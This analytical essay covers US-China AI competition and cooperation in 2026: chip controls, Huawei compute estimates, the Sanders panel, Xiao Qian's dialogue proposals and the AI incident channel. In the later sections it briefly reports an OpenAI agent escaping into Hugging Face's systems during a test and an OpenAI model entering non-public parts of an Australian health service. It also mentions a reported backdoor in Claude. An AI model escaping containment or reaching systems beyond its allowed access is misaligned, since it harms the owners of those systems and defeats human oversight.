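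Cottier and Bye estimated the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and worked out how many Huawei chips would fill them. Their estimate was the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much compute. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

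In November 2026 the Horinger data centre, one of China's biggest for AI, was still somewhat smaller than the leading American cluster in Harithas's paper. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. China could be hiding larger clusters, and Harithas thought it might do so in industrial sites such as aluminium smelters. It could also train one model across several data centres. But nothing visible at Horinger suggests that China is keeping pace.

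The gap in new chips is wider still. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The full Epoch AI report gives 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. This ratio overstates America's own advantage, because Nvidia sells to many countries. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Part of its 2026 production relies on foreign memory that it had stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The problem that Li Hang called "short-term" looks likely to last at least six years from the first controls.

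Rented chips make up some of the difference. ServerNews (2026), citing a *South China Morning Post* report, reports that China has access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s through foreign clouds in 2026, and that this is forecast to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The rented compute would then be slightly larger than Huawei's entire output this year. The forecast was published in October, before the new American rule, and may now be much too high.

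### The case for the controls and doubts about the long term

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under Joe Biden, makes a strong case for the controls in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. In 2019 Huawei designed what was on paper the world's most powerful AI chip, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made it. The United States then cut Huawei off from TSMC. By McGuire's account, Huawei made no AI chips until 2024, and its chip that year was substantially worse. McGuire argues that China has copied many industries, but that the most advanced chipmaking machines, which it cannot buy, are the hardest things in the world to copy.

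In the 2025 interview, McGuire underestimated Huawei's output, leaning towards the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips for the year. Epoch AI now estimates 800,000. McGuire's conclusion still holds, because even 1.5 million chips in 2026 would put Huawei's output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

Defenders also point to the effects of relaxing the controls. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Defenders do not promise a perfect embargo. FDD says that the controls are meant to slow China down and raise its costs, and that smuggled chips come in small, irregular batches that are hard to build a large system from. But FDD goes too far in treating the black market as proof of success, because a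 black market shows that Chinese buyers want more chips than they can get legally but is little evidence of how many get through.

Liu and Lee (2026), in *Strategic Stalemates*, still consider the long-term effectiveness of the controls "questionable", because they often increase China's self-reliance and research. They also argue that commercial AI chips and models do not fall under the national-security exception in world trade law, so strict controls may break its rules. Their worry about self-reliance has precedents, such as BeiDou, the satellite navigation system that China built for itself. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that history in comparing AI with earlier strategic technologies.

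Harithas expected nearly the opposite pattern, with China coping at first and falling behind later. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's up to 2030, which supports Harithas's view for that period. Evidence about later years is thin, and Liu and Lee could turn out to be right. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. Someone who expects the most important advances in AI before 2030 has good reason to value delaying China, even if the controls eventually strengthen its chip industry. For now, China has much less compute than it would have had without the controls, so "counterproductive" is too strong a word for their effect so far.

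### China's own draft controls on AI technology

China also restricts exports, and on 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the national list of those that companies may not export or may export only with permission. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure.

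EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) explains that most of the 40 additions in China's draft export controls are restrictions, not bans, and that the draft leaves some digital services outside its rules on large models. A foreign customer could therefore use some Chinese AI services even if the developer could not freely transfer the technology behind them. Companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft came out. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the revision is routine and not aimed at any country.

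The official justification is close to the American one. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) cites national security, the protection of core technology and a commitment to openness. Xiao's April warning about security becoming a tool of exclusion could apply to Beijing's list as well as Washington's, although the American controls have so far withheld far more from China than this draft would withhold from anyone.

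Nobody at I-AIIG appears to have commented publicly on the draft. Xue would be well placed to comment because the national committee he chairs advises the science ministry, one of the two ministries that issued the draft. There is no evidence that the ministry consulted him or the committee.

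## The case for cooperating on AI risk and the official talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, under Joe Biden, to discuss the risks of AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, credits that meeting with the agreement later that year to keep nuclear weapons under human control. This may overstate the meeting's role, since experts had already agreed on the principle in track-two dialogue. As both countries tightened their export controls, their governments held no further official talks on AI risk until after Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026.

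### Xue's argument on Capitol Hill

On 29 April, two weeks before that visit, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held a public panel at the Capitol on whether AI threatens human survival. Xue joined online from China. The other speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded the Future of Life Institute; David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal; and Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), all four speakers agreed that prominent scientists had not overstated the danger.

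Xue told Sanders that international efforts so far were "fragmented" because the risks are hard to foresee, the technology changes faster than the rules, and geopolitics makes it hard for the leading AI countries to design safeguards together. Most of his proposals concerned geopolitics.

He began by rejecting the "inaccurate narrative" that the United States and China are in an AI race. In I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), which gives a text of his answers, he says that many leading companies are now American or Chinese, but a disruptive invention could put companies from elsewhere in the lead. He therefore sees the real race as one among companies, to offer better models at less risk to society.

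He then argued that AI safety is a mutual interest, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". He therefore wanted the two countries to work together on safety standards, safety technology and "protocols for emergencies". He also wanted them to help other countries build their own abilities and so narrow the AI divide, the gap between countries that can build or use advanced AI and those that cannot.

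The claim about the race is the weakest part. Xue himself said in July that perhaps only China and the United States currently have the resources to build the most advanced models. And a race among companies is not obviously safer, because a company that fears losing customers has much the same reason to skimp on testing as a country that fears losing its lead.

Xiao Qian (2026) made a better argument in *Beyond the AI Race Reframing U.S.-China Relations in an Age of Uncertainty*, an essay that CISS posted on 12 May. She called the language of a race a defining feature of how the two countries discuss AI. According to AI Safety in China's summary, she argued that this language weakens the incentives for safety and deepens mistrust. It could have these effects even if the two countries really are in a race.

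Xue's point about shared danger is stronger. Criminals in one country could use a model from another to attack a power grid in a third, and if a laboratory lost control of an AI system, the harm might spread beyond the laboratory. This is a good reason for governments to warn each other, but it does not settle how much safety technology they should share, since a developer who can measure how well a model breaks into computer networks can also use the measurements to make it better at breaking in. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

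### Objections about Xue's posts and Beijing's motives

Criticism of the panel began before it took place. Fox News (2026) correctly reported that Xue chairs an expert committee backed by China's science ministry, but it also described him and Zeng as "officials", which exaggerates their role as professors who advise the government. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative Washington think tank, told Fox that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but thought them overstated. He objected to discussing them in partnership with "foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party".

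Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, brought up Tsinghua's ties to the Party and Beijing's decision to block Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up whose founders had already moved to Singapore. China was locking down its best AI, Harrigan argued, while Sanders was offering it a seat at the table in deciding how America handles the same technology. But a 75-minute online panel gave Xue no say in American law, and none of his answers asked the United States to slow down. (Zeng did say on the panel that he, Tegmark and Xue had all backed a statement against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Any such halt would apply to Chinese laboratories too.)

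Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, complained instead that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States "set the global standard", as quoted in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. A *Washington Post* editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy.

Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, leading American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones. In Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), he also says that competing with China does not rule out cooperating to make AI safe. This is a fair answer to anyone who objects to talking at all, but a less complete one to the worry about Xue's posts, because everyone knows that Xi speaks for China, while an audience may take a professor for an independent expert. Xue's account of Chinese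 regulation was mostly favourable. He said it "still has weaknesses and problems" but named none.

Two weeks later Bessent listed planned talks with China on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of Trump's Beijing visit. He could want both these talks and American control of the standards without contradiction. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, took a similar position in Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*, saying that the US government must talk to China about AI "from a position of strength".

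Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) made the most developed case against Beijing's motives on 21 May, in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. They cite the Sanders panel as one sign that China is using AI governance to gain influence, and argue that a country that sets the standards helps its own companies keep an advantage abroad. China has offered developing countries a series of initiatives since 2023, while cheap Chinese models that anyone can download are spreading. If Chinese rules spread with the models, Chinese companies will export more easily and American ones will face higher costs.

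They also argue that Chinese regulators see model safety first as the security of the regime. For example, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, one of CnAISDA's founding members, published a safety benchmark that covers "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty and history. This is a problem for mutual recognition of standards, one of the "safe zones" for cooperation that Xue proposes, according to I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). If the United States recognised a Chinese safety standard as a whole, it might be recognising censorship rules along with tests for dangerous abilities.

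The argument is weak against emergency protocols, which would not help anyone sell a model. Wong and Fedasiuk think Washington should take part in international AI bodies and shape the rules itself, which is nearly the opposite of Sobolik's advice.

### Xue in *People's Daily*

Xue gave Wong and Fedasiuk some support in an interview that *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper, published at the end of July. In the English translation from Pekingnology (2026), he says that Chinese companies may go to developing countries to install AI systems and build infrastructure, which would bring them "valuable growth opportunities". He also expects China to learn from the applications those countries invent. Narrowing the AI divide is therefore good business for China, but that doesn't make the help less useful to a country like Ethiopia, whose representative had told the interviewer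 that Chinese AI supported Amharic.

The tone was very different from April, when Xue spoke in Washington and treated the United States and China as partners with a common problem. In the interview he praised Xi's "vision and foresight" and said no other country was as proactive as China in guiding the development of AI. Asked whether other countries had made similar declarations or taken similar action, he said there was "little reason to expect more" from the United States at present, which made China's leadership more important.

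Some of the difference comes from the setting. The questions invited praise (one asked what global AI governance reveals about Chinese Communists), and a State Council adviser was unlikely to criticise the Party in its own newspaper. His remark about the United States also answered a question about national initiatives on global governance, so he was not necessarily predicting that the bilateral talks would fail. He was as worried about the risks as before. He called loss of control the most concerning kind of risk and said that AI must never reach the stage of improving itself without human engineers.

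Xue is less even-handed than he seemed on the April panel, but he wants to work with Americans, though the interview alone doesn't show it.

### Xiao's plan for the talks

Bessent said in May that the official talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but by August both governments were still preparing. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that former American officials saw a selfish reason to hold the talks, because they would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

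Xiao's *Foreign Policy* essay of 31 August was more critical of Beijing than anything in Xue's interview. Xiao wrote that China had not publicly set out a clear agenda or specific objectives for the talks, which left the United States to shape much of the agenda. She also complained that Washington wanted to discuss shared risks while treating China's frontier AI as a strategic threat and adding sanctions and export controls.

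She gave examples of distrust on both sides. Bessent had floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies after the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that came surprisingly close to the best American ones. A Chinese government database of software flaws had listed a "backdoor" in Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, and the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude.

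Xiao organised her proposals around three kinds of risk, which she took from the *International AI Safety Report*:

- **Misuse by non-state actors**, such as terrorists and criminal groups. She thought that this offered the clearest chance of early cooperation, starting with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The governments could agree on types of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activity.
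- **Malfunctions of frontier AI.** The two sides could compare how they test models before release, classify risks and report incidents. A joint technical working group would meet regularly.
- **Systemic risks**, or the effects of AI on society as a whole. She mentioned children, jobs and education, and thought that this might be the least politically sensitive area.

The plan is sensible, but its first part is harder to agree on than Xiao's heading suggests. Terrorists will not follow a voluntary list of forbidden cyberattacks, so the list would mainly restrain the two governments, which may want to keep the option of carrying out such attacks. Systemic risks are easier to discuss, but officials could talk amicably about children and AI without making a serious accident any less likely.

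One of her arguments for cooperation is also weak. She cites a report that during a test, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that acts by itself) escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. The incident is a good reason to worry about agents, but anyone can download an open model, so using one does not require the two countries to cooperate.

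Xiao asked the governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. This would restrict Washington more, since it has imposed far more of these measures. But Beijing's draft export list of October 2026 also came shortly before a planned round of talks. She did not ask the United States to drop its existing controls, so an American could accept her request and still believe that the controls work.

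### From emergency protocols to the incident channel

Xiao's most practical suggestion was that relevant agencies in each country name emergency contact points for AI. She feared that one government might mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack and retaliate before it understood what had happened. Contact points would need less preparation than a full crisis system and could grow into one later.

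Less than a month afterwards, the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel. Put in order, the steps look like a success for the leaders of I-AIIG:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 April | Xue proposes "protocols for emergencies", according to I-AIIG's text |
| 12 May | Xiao proposes ways to communicate about AI incidents |
| 31 August | Xiao proposes emergency contact points |
| 20 September | Chinese and American negotiators discuss AI in New York |
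| Before the September summit | US officials announce plans for an incident line |
| 25–26 September | Both governments announce the incident channel |

The first step is less certain than it looks. In Pekingnology's transcript of the panel, Xue speaks only of "protocols", without "for emergencies", and I-AIIG's own news report has "interoperability protocols", or rules that let technical systems work together. The transcript is imperfect, since it has Xue advising against heavy punishment "when it may not work", where the institute's text has the more plausible "when nudge may work". But the audience in Washington may never have heard him mention emergencies.

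The American announcement also counts against the theory that Xue or Xiao was behind the channel. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the New York talks, but does not mention an incident line. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials announced the plan before the leaders met. Influence from advisers in Beijing would more likely appear in a Chinese proposal, and Xiao had just complained that China had not published a clear agenda.

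Xiao might also have reached American officials through *Foreign Policy* or the former officials she meets in track-two dialogue. But she was not the only one to suggest the idea. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had suggested incident reporting and crisis communication on 14 May, and Washington and Moscow had crisis lines during the Cold War. Prominent figures in technology and politics had also spent weeks calling for stricter rules on AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). An official who credited the essays, or a negotiating draft that borrowed from them, would be stronger evidence of influence, but neither seems to have come to light. The dates show only that Xue and Xiao publicly supported a good idea before the governments adopted it.

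The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text used "AI" in both places. Super intelligence is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it. The difference in wording may be harmless, but most AI researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and a channel limited to those systems would have no incidents to handle yet.

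Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, a technical accident could still look like an attack.

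In a June 2026 case, OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records. Nobody outside the two governments can say whether the United States would have to report such an incident to China. It is also unclear who should give the warning if someone in a third country downloads a Chinese model and loses control of it.

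### Chips and the November round

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports September results on AI, tariffs, coal, military crisis communications and chemicals used to make fentanyl, but none on chip controls. Officials may have discussed the chip dispute privately, even though the published agreement doesn't address it.

The dispute soon returned. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen, the United States announced its new limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. Xiao had warned against exactly this timing. The leaders met anyway and talked about AI, so new restrictions do not always prevent talks between leaders. They might do more harm to technical meetings, which depend on officials and researchers being willing to share information.

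It is unclear whether the AI dialogue itself met in November. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. On 10 November Bessent still described the incident channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later the governments had not announced a date for the dialogue, and no report of a separate session seems to have appeared since. The governments may have counted the leaders' meeting on 19 November as the promised exchange.

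That meeting settled few details. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said that he would not allow strong regulations to control and suppress the technology. Xi, by contrast, called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

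Bessent is more definite in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), where he says the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This would go well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But in the same interview he described the agreement as a rule for "major" military operations, which would leave out most uses of AI in war. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes Xi only on the general need to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, and mentions no military agreement.

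Even the broad version would leave much to dispute, since an officer who spends two seconds approving a target an AI system chose is in some sense involved. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
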